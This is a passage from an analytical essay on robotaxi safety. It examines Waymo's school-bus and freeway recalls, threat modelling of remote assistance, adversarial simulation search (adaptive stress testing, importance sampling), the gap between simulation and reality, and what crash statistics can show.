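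Whether a car should act on a "No" also depends on the probability its software had already assigned to the signals being on. Suppose that probability is 90% and agents are wrong 2% of the time (both figures are invented). In 1,000 such cases, the signals are on 900 times, and agents wrongly answer "No" in 18 of them. The signals are off 100 times, and agents correctly answer "No" in 98. So 18 of the 116 "No" answers, or about 16%, would send the car past a loading bus. If the initial probability were only 50%, the share would fall to 2%.

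A car could therefore accept one remote agent's "No" when it has only weak evidence that a school bus is loading, and wait or ask a second agent when its evidence is strong. The second agent would help less if both agents saw the same poor image. Extra questions also take up staff time, which ran short during San Francisco's power cut, but waiting for one bus to finish loading usually causes only a short delay.

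### A threat model drawn up afterwards

A threat model of this encounter would start with what needs protection, namely the children and, more specifically, the integrity of the car's decision about whether it may pass the bus. The table lists the sources the car relies on for that decision and what happens if each one is wrong.

| Source the car relies on | If it is wrong | A check that might catch the error | Would ordinary hazard analysis list it? |
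|---|---|---|---|
| The camera's view of the lights and stop arm | The car treats the bus as parked | Wait behind or opposite any stopped school bus until its signals are in clear view | Yes, a hidden signal is a triggering condition |
| The prediction of what the bus will do | The car moves to get out of its way | Let no prediction override active signals | Yes, if the team examines the command to drive off, as STPA does |
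| The remote agent's answer | The car passes the bus | Compare the answer with the car's own detections | Yes, since STPA includes human controllers and ISO 21448 covers remote assistance |
| The behaviour of other traffic | The car or the agent assumes the lights are off | Give passing cars no weight as evidence about the signals | Perhaps |
| The link to remote staff | An intruder sends a false "No" | Authenticate each answer and record who gave it | Probably not, but a TARA would |

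Safety engineers already have methods that would produce most of these entries. FMEA might miss the prediction error because no part failed, but a team that asked when setting off would be dangerous should find it. Only the intruder entry clearly needs security analysis, and nobody has suggested that an intruder was involved in Austin.

Threat modelling is more useful here because of where it puts the trust boundary. An engineer drawing the system might put the company's own staff inside that boundary because they correct the car's errors. A security engineer would treat their answers as information from outside the car that could be wrong, late or forged, and would ask what the car does in each case. School Bus Fleet reports that a Senate investigation has since raised concerns about robotaxi companies' use of remote staff.

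An analyst could have listed the agent's answer in such a table as a possible source of error before the January incident, without the hindsight that the NTSB's description provides, because the regulator had already raised the point. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent to Waymo on 3 December 2025, 40 days before the incident, asked in its first question about the role of remote assistance around stopped school buses and the criteria that the software or the staff used to decide whether a car could proceed.

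Before the August fault, anyone could have asked whether another goal could override a stop, but predicting that a new forecasting method would trigger an old courtesy feature is much harder. A real threat model would also contain hundreds of entries that never led to an incident, and the table does not show how highly a team would have ranked these five.

### Other routes to the same violation

When security engineers find a flaw, they usually look for the same mistake elsewhere in the system and for other routes to the same result. A fleet that drives two million miles a week will come across many such weaknesses even if no attacker is looking for them.

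Waymo had early evidence that its cars could pass a stopped school bus for more than one reason. The Atlanta incidents began in May 2025, before the August release that contained the fault. According to a summary of TechCrunch's *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin*, Waymo said that in the incident in the Atlanta video, the bus had partly blocked a driveway and kept the car from detecting its signals. Correcting the priority given to waiting would not help when a car can't detect the signals or a remote agent makes a mistake. Waymo's update also included other improvements to behaviour around school buses, which the recall report doesn't describe, so the company may have looked for variants of the fault.

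Waymo's freeway recall is a clearer example of an early remedy failing to prevent a variant of the original problem. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records that on 11 and 19 April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into planned roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had added measures including better awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered lanes under construction, this time by driving between the cones that separated those lanes from the open one. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles. The new software is better at recognising construction zones and slows the car when it may be in one.

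Some of these failures resemble the school-bus fault in that the software may have had a reason to stop and given it too little weight. Waymo attributes the Bay Area entries to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The flooded-road recall covered 3,791 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty car that detected water it might not be able to cross, on a road with a 40 mph limit, and drove on at reduced speed, so perception was not the problem.

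That description is too broad to guide a search, though, because a car that gave priority to every reason to stop would never get anywhere. The recall reports also don't show that the faults share any code. It would be more practical to list every rule that can end a wait at a legally required stop, then test each one with a school bus, a level crossing and a police officer's raised hand. These tests would have a fair chance of exposing the August fault, but they would not expose faults involving floods.

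On 20 June 2026, a car from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, drove into thick smoke at a fire scene in Las Vegas that had no cones around it. It braked hard and stopped, and a remote employee backed it out, Quartz (2026) reports. Zoox recalled the software on 105 vehicles because it might not detect and respond to heavy smoke, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). A search for variants of this failure would include tests with steam, dust and fog, and at scenes where nobody has yet put out cones. A design that simply distrusted remote staff would have drawbacks, since a remote employee got the car out of the smoke in Las Vegas.

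### Restrictions while a fix is unproven

Security teams often switch off a vulnerable feature until they are confident in a patch. Waymo did something similar on the day of the April flooding incident, when it narrowed its cars' operational design domain while engineers worked on a final remedy. It used weather controls and map changes to keep the cars away from fast roads with a raised risk of flooding.

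Despite the restrictions, several Waymos encountered floodwater in Atlanta in May, and one needed recovery, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. SFist (2026) reports that Waymo then suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas. Such restrictions need checking like any other fix, because they work only if the company can predict where the water will be.

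In November 2025, the Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law around school buses. Waymo refused. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Carnegie Mellon safety expert Philip Koopman asks what criteria a company should use to decide whether to suspend service when it has documented proof that its software is breaking traffic law. He points out that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars.

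Under the district's request, Waymo would have lost more than eight hours of service each school day, including both rush hours, and no company can guarantee perfect compliance. A narrower restriction could have covered only streets with bus stops at the times when buses use them. In April 2026, months after refusing the request, Waymo restricted driving near possible floods after one incident and on freeways after six. The number of incidents alone therefore doesn't explain why it had kept its cars running after 19 violations in Austin. It may have judged each violation less dangerous. In the recall report, Waymo noted that a car passing a bus could still detect and avoid pedestrians, but this ability offers less protection when the bus hides a child.

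### Whether the fix worked

In December 2025 Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the November updates had improved performance around school buses "to a level better than human drivers" (KSAT, *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school buses*, 2025). A security team would check such a claim by repeating the original attack on the patched system, trying variations and then watching for new reports. Waymo told NHTSA that it had validated the update before installing it, but the recall report gives no details of the tests.

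Some later reports came from cameras that Waymo does not control. Austin's school buses record vehicles that pass them, and the district sends the violations to police, according to Education Week (2026). The district reported another violation on 14 January, involving a bus on a special-needs route. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* (2026) reports that the NTSB opened its investigation on 23 January and is also looking into an incident on 25 March.

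On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the remedy. The query will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. It could lead to a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the remedy failed.

The incident rate could have fallen a lot even though most incidents came after the fix, because the period after the fix was longer. Austin's schools had been open for about three months of the school year before the fix, and were open for about nine months between the fix and the query. If NHTSA had found, for example, 40 incidents before the fix and 60 after it, the rate would have halved, from about 13 a month to about 7. The actual totals are confidential. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School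 Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the filing lists eight traffic citations from Austin. The district had counted 24 violations by January, so the two sets of figures are probably not comparable.

NHTSA's definition is also wider than the fault in the recall. It asked Waymo about any case in which a car passed a school bus that had its stop arm out, whatever the cause. The November patch may have completely corrected the August fault while cars continued to pass buses for other reasons, as on 12 January. The danger to a child at the bus stop is the same whatever the cause, but engineers need to know the cause to decide what to repair next.

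Waymo replied to the query that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). If this account is complete, it is encouraging. Austin logged 19 violations in roughly the first 13 weeks of the 2025 school year. At that pace, the 20 or so school weeks between the end of March and the query would have produced about 29 more. A fall to zero would be very unlikely to be luck, and it would suggest that changes made after the November patch were responsible, because violations had continued for four months after Waymo installed it.

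But citations don't capture every incident. Waymo's own monitoring found the earliest known incident caused by the August fault, which happened on 22 September 2025 and did not lead to a citation. An incident can also go uncited because the bus has no camera or the police don't act on the video. Confirming the improvement would require Waymo's records of every time a car passed a bus with active signals.

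### The missing denominator

When the NTSB opened its investigation, Peña said that Waymo's cars "safely navigate thousands of school bus encounters weekly" across the country and that their performance was "superior to human drivers". According to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, he also said that none of the incidents under investigation had involved a collision, and that human drivers in Austin had been committing more than 10,000 school-bus violations a year.

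The human total is much larger than Waymo's 24, but human drivers also meet far more buses. A fair rate would divide illegal passes by the number of times a vehicle met a stopped bus with active signals and was legally required to wait. Peña's "encounters" may include moving buses, parked buses and buses across a divided road. The comparison should also use the same city, hours and types of street.

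Waymo's claim to be safer than human drivers around school buses may be true, but the published figures can't establish it, because the number of encounters with loading buses isn't public for either group. Suppose human drivers in Austin meet loading buses 5 million times a year and pass them illegally 10,000 times, or once in 500 encounters. If Waymo's 24 violations came from 10,000 encounters, its rate was about one in 420, slightly worse than the human rate. If they came from 50,000, its rate was about one in 2,100, or four times better.

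In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its vehicles had encountered a stopped school bus. Comparing Waymo with human drivers would also require a count of the human drivers who stopped, which Austin's stop-arm cameras don't provide because they capture only vehicles that fail to stop.

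## Computer search for crash scenarios

Waymo learned of its school-bus faults after its cars had passed loading buses on public roads. A developer can look for such faults earlier by using a program as the adversary in a simulator. The program controls other traffic, pedestrians, weather or sensor noise, and changes them until the driving system fails. This is the most direct borrowing from security practice, although many of the failures come from triggering conditions that could arise on an ordinary street without any malice.

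### The most probable route to a failure

One search method, adaptive stress testing (AST), comes from aviation. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applied it to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. A failure meant that two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

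The simulation advances in steps. At each step the program picks a disturbance *x*, such as a turn by one of the pilots, and a probability model built from data or expert knowledge gives the chance of that disturbance in the current situation *s*. The program looks for the sequence that maximises

*p*(*x*₀ | *s*₀) × *p*(*x*₁ | *s*₁) × … × *p*(*x*ₙ | *s*ₙ)

on condition that the sequence ends in a failure. It learns by trial and error from a reward with three parts:

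- log *p*(*x* | *s*) at every step before the end
- a fixed bonus if the run ends in a failure
- −*d* if it does not, where *d* is how far the aircraft were from a collision at their closest

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most probable run that ends in failure gets the highest reward among such runs. The program can use the distance *d* to improve its search before it has found any failure.

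For each run, the search program resets the simulator to the same starting situation, chooses disturbances until the run ends, and adds up the reward. It uses the total to decide which disturbances to try next. The program doesn't need access to the internals of the system under test. Lee and colleagues had only a compiled version of ACAS X, so they controlled the seeds from which the simulator generates its random events. Replaying the same seeds reproduces a failure exactly.

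A computer search found near collisions from 18 of 100 starting situations with two aircraft and from 25 of 100 with three. In a comparison on two-aircraft encounters, ordinary random simulation found none in the same computing time. In one of the three-aircraft failures, every aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two, and all three pilots got the same instruction. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it. But when the search finds nothing, the engineers can't tell whether no failure was possible or the program missed one.

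The probability term matters because an opponent with enough freedom can nearly always cause a crash. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into your lane at the last moment. The invented figures below compare two crashes, each three steps long.

| Crash | Probability of each step | Product | Sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian waits, then throws himself at the car | 0.5, 0.001, 0.001 | 1 in 2 million | −14.5 |
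| A pedestrian crosses normally while the sensors misjudge her speed | 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 | 1 in 100 | −4.6 |

With the logarithms, the program returns the second crash, which gives the engineers a fault they can repair. Without them, both crashes get the same bonus, and the program may well return the first, which no driver could have avoided.

### A car at a pedestrian crossing

Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the method to cars. Their simulated car approaches a crossing at 25 mph. At each step, the program sets the acceleration of one or two pedestrians and adds errors to the car's measurements of their positions and speeds. The driving software is a simple model for following other vehicles, adapted to treat the nearest pedestrian in the road as the vehicle ahead. It ignores anyone still on the pavement. Koren and colleagues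 knew this was unsafe and wanted to see whether the search could exploit it.

Koren and colleagues ran a computer search for crashes from three starting arrangements of a car and pedestrians. In one, a pedestrian kept walking into the car's path, and the car reacted too late because it was not monitoring the area beyond the kerb. The remedy is to make the car monitor that area. In the other two, a pedestrian turned towards the car and walked into it, and Koren and colleagues blamed the pedestrian.

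The probability term therefore makes the crashes less contrived, but not necessarily useful. The program's target was any collision, so if the most likely one from a given start is the pedestrian's fault, the program returns it. Koren and colleagues suggest counting only collisions for which the car is responsible, which requires a formal rule for assigning blame. *SaFeR* (2026) instead restricts the opponent to traffic that is difficult but leaves the car some way of avoiding a crash. This restriction may still allow cases where no driver could have recognised the only escape in time.

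The reward used by Koren and colleagues can also favour less probable crashes, because it replaces the log probability with −log(1 + *M*), where *M* measures how far a disturbance is from the expected one, relative to normal variation. Their pedestrian model follows a bell curve, so ten steps of *M* = 1 are far more probable than nine steps of *M* = 0 and one of *M* = 10. Yet the total reward is −6.9 for the first sequence and −2.4, which is higher, for the second. A team that wants the most probable crash should use the log probability itself, as Lee and colleagues did.

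### From hostile traffic back to a crash rate

AST finds a likely crash but doesn't say how often the car will crash. Counting crashes in the hostile traffic would exaggerate the rate enormously. Importance sampling corrects the count by giving each run a weight:

weight = probability of the run in ordinary traffic / probability of the run in hostile traffic

crash rate ≈ sum of the weights of the runs that crashed / number of runs

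If the program makes a certain crash 50 times more likely, that crash counts as one fiftieth of a crash. The estimate is right on average as long as the hostile traffic can produce every crash that ordinary traffic can.

Simulating hostile traffic can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. When failures are rare, the relative standard error of the estimated failure rate is about 1/√*k*, where *k* is the number of failures observed. A standard error of 10% therefore requires about 100 failures. At one failure per million encounters, that means about 100 million ordinary runs. If hostile traffic makes every failure 10,000 times more likely, one run in 100 fails, and about 10,000 runs are enough. Each of the 100 failures has a weight of 1/10,000, so the estimate is 100 × 1/10,000 ÷ 10,000, or one in a million.

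The example assumes equal weights. Suppose instead that 99 of the failures have that weight, but the last involves a manoeuvre that the program seldom tried, and its weight is 1/100. That one run adds 0.01 to the sum, slightly more than the other 99 together, so a batch of runs that happened to miss it would give about half the estimate and look just as precise. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* notes that such variance can make importance sampling severely inefficient in complex scenes, and that many methods handle only short stretches of road with few road users.

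Importance sampling requires a probability for every choice an ordinary driver might make. Engineers can estimate these probabilities from recorded traffic, but they can't estimate the frequency of attacks that way, so they can't use importance sampling to calculate an attack rate from the results of a search for attacks.

### Rare hostile moves in natural traffic

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) applied importance sampling to longer drives in busier traffic. The simulated vehicles behave like the drivers in two large Michigan data sets nearly all the time, but at critical moments a neural network sets the probability that the most threatening vehicle makes a hostile move, such as cutting in. This builds on *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial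 environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021), which found that a few hostile changes to natural traffic were enough to shorten the test distance without biasing the result. Altering so few decisions keeps most of the factors that make up a run's weight close to 1, so the weights vary less.

Training the network was difficult because most moments of driving provide no information about crashes. The team kept only the moments when another vehicle's move could affect the risk, and joined them as if they were consecutive. In a preliminary experiment, this discarded 99.3% of the steps. The same learning algorithm made no progress when trained on all the data.

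The table gives the number of runs needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%.

| Test | Ordinary traffic | With hostile moves | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane motorway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane motorway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,800 | 2,400 times |
| Real car on a motorway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
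| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

On the 400-metre motorway, crashes were about 20,000 times as frequent with hostile moves as without. About 9,400 runs would have been enough with equal weights, but the uneven weights made the test roughly ten times longer.

The track tests mainly covered planning and control. The car was real, but the other vehicles existed only in the simulator, which sent their positions to the car by radio, so its cameras and lidar had no traffic to detect. Feng and colleagues also used a simplified traffic model on the tracks, for convenience. The last two rows show how much testing the method can save, but they do not provide a crash rate for Michigan's roads.

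### Generators built on diffusion and world models

Fixing the most probable failure may leave others untouched. Diffusion models, which are neural networks that turn random noise into realistic data such as images in small steps, can help because they generate many different examples. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) trains one to produce failures of every kind, in proportion to how probable they are. The model matched the true spread of failures better than earlier methods on five test problems, the largest of which had 1,200 variables.

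*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) uses diffusion models to generate sensor noise, and up to 21% of the samples caused a collision. In one scenario, an older search method caused collisions at a higher rate, but it produced too few examples of some failures and far too many of a rare one. The share of samples that end in a crash is therefore a poor measure of how well a search covers the possible crashes.

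Two papers from September 2026 use diffusion models to create adversarial scenarios for driving software without access to its internals. In *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles*, the model steers one hostile vehicle and the car under test can react to it, so crashes develop from the interaction instead of following a script. Most generators take the vehicles' opening positions from recorded traffic and change only what happens next, which limits how dangerous their scenarios can be. The model in *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* also generates the opening positions, and learns from simulated runs which ones lead to dangerous situations.

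These methods can test a camera only if the simulator also produces images. A world model does this with a neural network that generates what the sensors would record next, given what the car does. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) runs a driving model inside a world model and reports two checks. Recorded human drives completed all 90 test events in the simulation, so the world model did not cause failures by itself. Generated versions of real frames led to the same decision to go or stop as the originals 99.0% of the time.

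But both checks stay close to what really happened. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) warns that world models can look convincing and still respond wrongly once the car leaves the recorded path. A search for crashes deliberately pushes the car off that path. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, the other road users also follow their recorded routes whatever the car does, so they can't brake for it or make room.

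### Whether simulated failures recur

Few experiments replay a simulated failure with a full-size car. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) reports one, at a California test site of which the team had built a detailed digital copy. In the scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. A program varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating, and how long they hesitated. In 2% of 1,294 simulated runs, the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian, which the team counted as unsafe.

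The team then repeated seven of the cases with a Lincoln running Apollo and a dummy on a motorised platform.

| Result in simulation | Runs on the track | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5, including one collision |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 5 | 0 |

The simulation was a good guide to where to look, but eight runs of two cases are too few to estimate the share of unsafe runs precisely. Even if the runs were independent, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter to nine in ten.

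Repeated runs of the same test could also give very different results. In one case, the closest distance ranged from 3 to 14 metres. Some of the variation arose because a person had to start the dummy by hand. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator did not fully model a slight slope. Even identical simulations gave different results, because the driving software did not behave exactly the same way each time. In the collision, the software failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. Planning caused four of the other five unsafe runs, in which the car switched between giving way and going first, and a wrong prediction caused the fifth.

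*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes false alarms, which waste engineers' time, from false confidence, where a car passes in simulation and fails in reality. False confidence is harder to notice because nobody repeats a passed test on the track without a special reason. False confidence can also account for many failures. At the rates Fremont and colleagues found, 1,000 simulated cases would include 20 unsafe ones, about 12 of which would also be unsafe in reality. If one in 15 of the other 980 were unsafe in reality, they would add about 65 failures. The true number is probably much lower, because Fremont's team chose mostly borderline cases, but even a small error rate matters in a group that large.

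Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality. Most of the studies try to narrow this gap, but a test that uses more realistic images or sensor models may still have a different result on the road. The reviewers call for benchmarks that pair simulated and physical runs and report every combination of pass and fail, as the table above does for one junction.

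How realistic a simulator must be depends on its use. Testers interviewed at several companies for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) said that a simulator good enough for testing planning may be unsuitable for testing perception, because reflections, shadows and materials are hard to reproduce. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) describes two ways to check simulated rain. One measures how closely it resembles real rain, and the other tests whether the perception system gives the same output in both. The second is more relevant to safety engineers, but it must be repeated whenever the perception software changes.

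### When the traffic model is wrong

Even with a perfect image of the street, the estimated crash rate could be wrong. Importance sampling uses a model of how people drive to convert the crash rate in hostile traffic into a rate for ordinary traffic, and that model may be wrong in the rare cases that cause crashes. If real drivers made the decisive cut-in five times as often as in the model, the true rate in the earlier example would be five crashes per million encounters, but the calculation would still give one per million with a standard error of 10%. More runs would reduce the standard error without correcting the estimate.

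There can be very little data on such cases. In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*, Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) used recordings to estimate how quickly vehicles change between states such as driving fast and braking. One common change occurred 2,870 times, but starting to brake while crossing a junction at speed occurred only twice. Under the distribution they assume, two observations are compatible with any rate from about 200 to 5,000 an hour. They point out that car companies have far more data, but a larger collection will also contain events recorded only twice.

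People can also change their behaviour when a collision threatens, and a model can miss this. Koren and colleagues' simulated pedestrian is as likely to keep walking when a car is approaching as on an empty street. Lee and colleagues' simulated pilots did not receive the early traffic warnings that real pilots do, so sudden manoeuvres towards another aircraft were even rarer in reality than the model predicted. A search makes such errors worse because it looks for whatever produces a failure. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* notes that a search can exploit weaknesses in the simulator as easily as weaknesses in the car.

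One reply is to build better traffic models. Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, train a neural network on vehicle trajectories and add components that refine how it generates dangerous encounters, so that these occur about as often as in real traffic. Developers can check the result only against recorded dangerous encounters, which are scarce. Qian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems*, select test cases from a very large study of everyday driving instead of generating traffic, so that the selection is representative and also covers high-risk cases. But the selection cannot include kinds of crashes that the study never recorded, and the recorded drivers do not react to the car being tested.

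Developers can also test how much their doubtful assumptions affect the estimated crash rate. Changing the assumed frequency of a cut-in changes only the weights given to the simulated runs, so developers can recalculate the rate for several traffic models without running new simulations. If the rate stays acceptable when dangerous cut-ins are assumed to be ten times as common, uncertainty about their frequency matters less. Otherwise, the developers know they need data on how often cut-ins happen.

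The probabilities matter much less for finding faults. A car that ignores people on the pavement needs a repair whether they step into the road once a day or once a year, and a track test can confirm the fault. Lambertenghi and colleagues likewise separate evidence that a set of tests can find failures from evidence about how often those failures will happen.

A search can also compare two versions of a system. Lee and colleagues ran the aircraft collision avoidance system ACAS X alongside its predecessor and searched for encounters in which only one of them failed. For each kind of failure, they searched from 2,700 starting situations, and found 28 near collisions with ACAS X alone and 39 with the older system alone. Errors in the pilot model affect both counts, so they distort the comparison less than they would distort a crash rate, but they don't always cancel out. For example, ACAS X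 alerts pilots later, which can be a disadvantage when aircraft climb or descend steeply, so a model with too few steep climbs would make it look better than it is.

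## Driving records, safety cases and approval rules

A simulated crash rate depends on a model of how people drive, but a record of real driving doesn't. Because the record includes every crash, whatever its cause, it is the most direct evidence about failures that engineers didn't anticipate. Its value depends on how many miles it covers and whether future driving resembles the driving recorded.

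### Waymo's record and an outside check

Waymo reports on its safety page that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five urban areas through June 2026. It compares the number of crashes its cars had, regardless of fault, with the number average human drivers would have over the same distance in the same places.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
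|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The human figures come from police reports and mileage data for passenger vehicles. They exclude freeways and give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. Waymo also adjusts the human injury rate upward because about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower.

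The last row of the table is based on very few crashes. Waymo says it had 55 fewer serious crashes than expected, or about three instead of 58. A count of three is consistent with a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8 over that distance, and even 8.8 is only 15% of 58. The count could still rise, because Waymo marks a crash as "unknown" until it obtains the police report.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers. Its researchers reviewed the crash reports that companies filed from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) counts 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. According to Smart Cities Dive, Waymo's rate was 1.28 per million miles, 68%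 lower than the human rate of 4.06. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where there was little data.

IIHS also found 81% fewer injury crashes. Waymo told Claims Journal (2026) that this result validates its own figure of 79% for its first 56.7 million miles. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers the same distance. But the two studies cover largely the same driving, and both depend on Waymo's mileage figures and crash reports, so their agreement supports the method of comparison but adds little new evidence about how safe the cars are.

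The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that robotaxis often drive empty, which lowers the number of injuries even if the driving is no better. Empty cars can't explain why Waymo has 93% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians. The article also notes that Waymo's cars did not use freeways during the IIHS study, so the result doesn't apply to freeway driving. Nor does it apply to other companies, because they don't publish their driverless mileage.

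### What a clean record can rule out

Suppose crashes of some kind happen independently at a rate of *r* per mile. The chance of seeing none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *r* = 2.996 / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

Waymo reports no serious-injury crashes in three of its five areas and describes each result as a 100% reduction. The statistical rule of three gives a more useful reading. If no such crashes occur in n miles, the 95% upper confidence bound on the crash rate is about 3/n per mile.

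| Area | Miles | Upper bound, per million miles | Human rate, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The driving record in Los Angeles rules out a serious-crash rate close to that of human drivers. The Austin record barely rules it out, and in Atlanta a fleet as dangerous as human drivers could easily have had no serious crash yet.

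Deaths are rarer, so comparing death rates takes far more miles. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is no worse than human drivers. That figure is 3 divided by the national rate they used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The federal estimate for 2024 was 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, which lowers the requirement to 250 million miles.

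Waymo has now driven about that far, but its cars have been in fatal crashes. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. If such crashes count, one death raises the required distance from 275 million miles to about 435 million, and two deaths raise it to about 580 million.

The two rates also use different units. Waymo counts vehicles involved in crashes, while the national rate is based on deaths, and one death can involve several vehicles. For crashes of all kinds, the national figures for 2022 were 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing Waymo's figure with the 1.9 instead of the 3.3 would make its cars look about 1.7 times as dangerous as they are.

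Estimating a fleet's death rate precisely takes many more miles than showing that the rate is below an unacceptable level. An estimate within 20% of the true rate, with 95% confidence, requires about 96 recorded deaths, since 1.96/√96 is 0.2. At the human death rate, a fleet would need to drive 8.8 billion miles to record that many. The calculation also assumes that the driving software stays the same, but Waymo changes its software regularly. The release behind the school-bus recall introduced a new fault, which miles driven before the release could not have revealed.

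### Danger spread over many rare causes

Developers improve their cars by finding the cause of each incident and removing it. Philip Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon safety expert, argued in a 2018 talk, *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling*, that this method may stop working. If most of the danger comes from a very large number of very rare causes (a "heavy tail"), each new incident will have a new cause, and removing it will hardly reduce the total danger.

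The example below compares two fleets that both start with one dangerous incident per million miles. Each drives 300 million miles, and its engineers permanently remove every cause the first time it appears.

| | 100 causes | 100,000 causes |
|---|---|---|
| Each cause appears once in | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Causes found and removed | 95 | about 300 |
| Share of the danger removed | 95% | 0.3% |
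| Incidents afterwards | One in 20 million miles | One in about 1 million miles |

A cause stays hidden with probability e^(−3), or 5%, in the first fleet and e^(−0.003), or 99.7%, in the second. The second team has fixed three times as many faults, with almost no benefit.

To estimate what share of future incidents will come from causes nobody has seen, developers can divide the number of causes that have appeared exactly once by the total number of incidents. I. J. Good developed this method from an idea of Alan Turing's. If 40 of 50 incidents each had a cause of their own and the other ten shared a few causes, the estimate is about 80%. The incidents have to date from before any causes were repaired, because a repaired cause can't appear again.

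The answer also depends on how engineers define a cause. They could count the recalls over smoke, floods and closed roads as three separate causes, or as one weakness in recognising that a road has become unusable. A general remedy, such as slowing down whenever the scene is hard to interpret, could remove thousands of rare causes that nobody has identified. Koopman's argument therefore applies most strongly to developers who fix only the specific case each time.

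The measured crash rate remains valid despite the heavy tail of rare causes. Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles already includes crashes from the rare causes that happened to occur, and the next 271 million miles on similar streets should bring a similar number of crashes from new causes. The tail does limit how far the rate will fall as engineers address past incidents.

### Attacks and the crash record

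Deliberate attacks are harder to cover, because the crash rate they cause is the product of two numbers:

crashes from attacks per mile = attacks per mile × chance that an attack causes a crash

If nobody attacked the cars in 271 million miles, attacks were very rare during that period. But the driving record can't be used to estimate how likely an attack is to cause a crash, because it would look the same whether attacks always caused a crash or never did. If ten people had independently tried the same attack and all failed, the 95% upper bound on its success rate would still be 26%, however many ordinary miles the fleet had driven.

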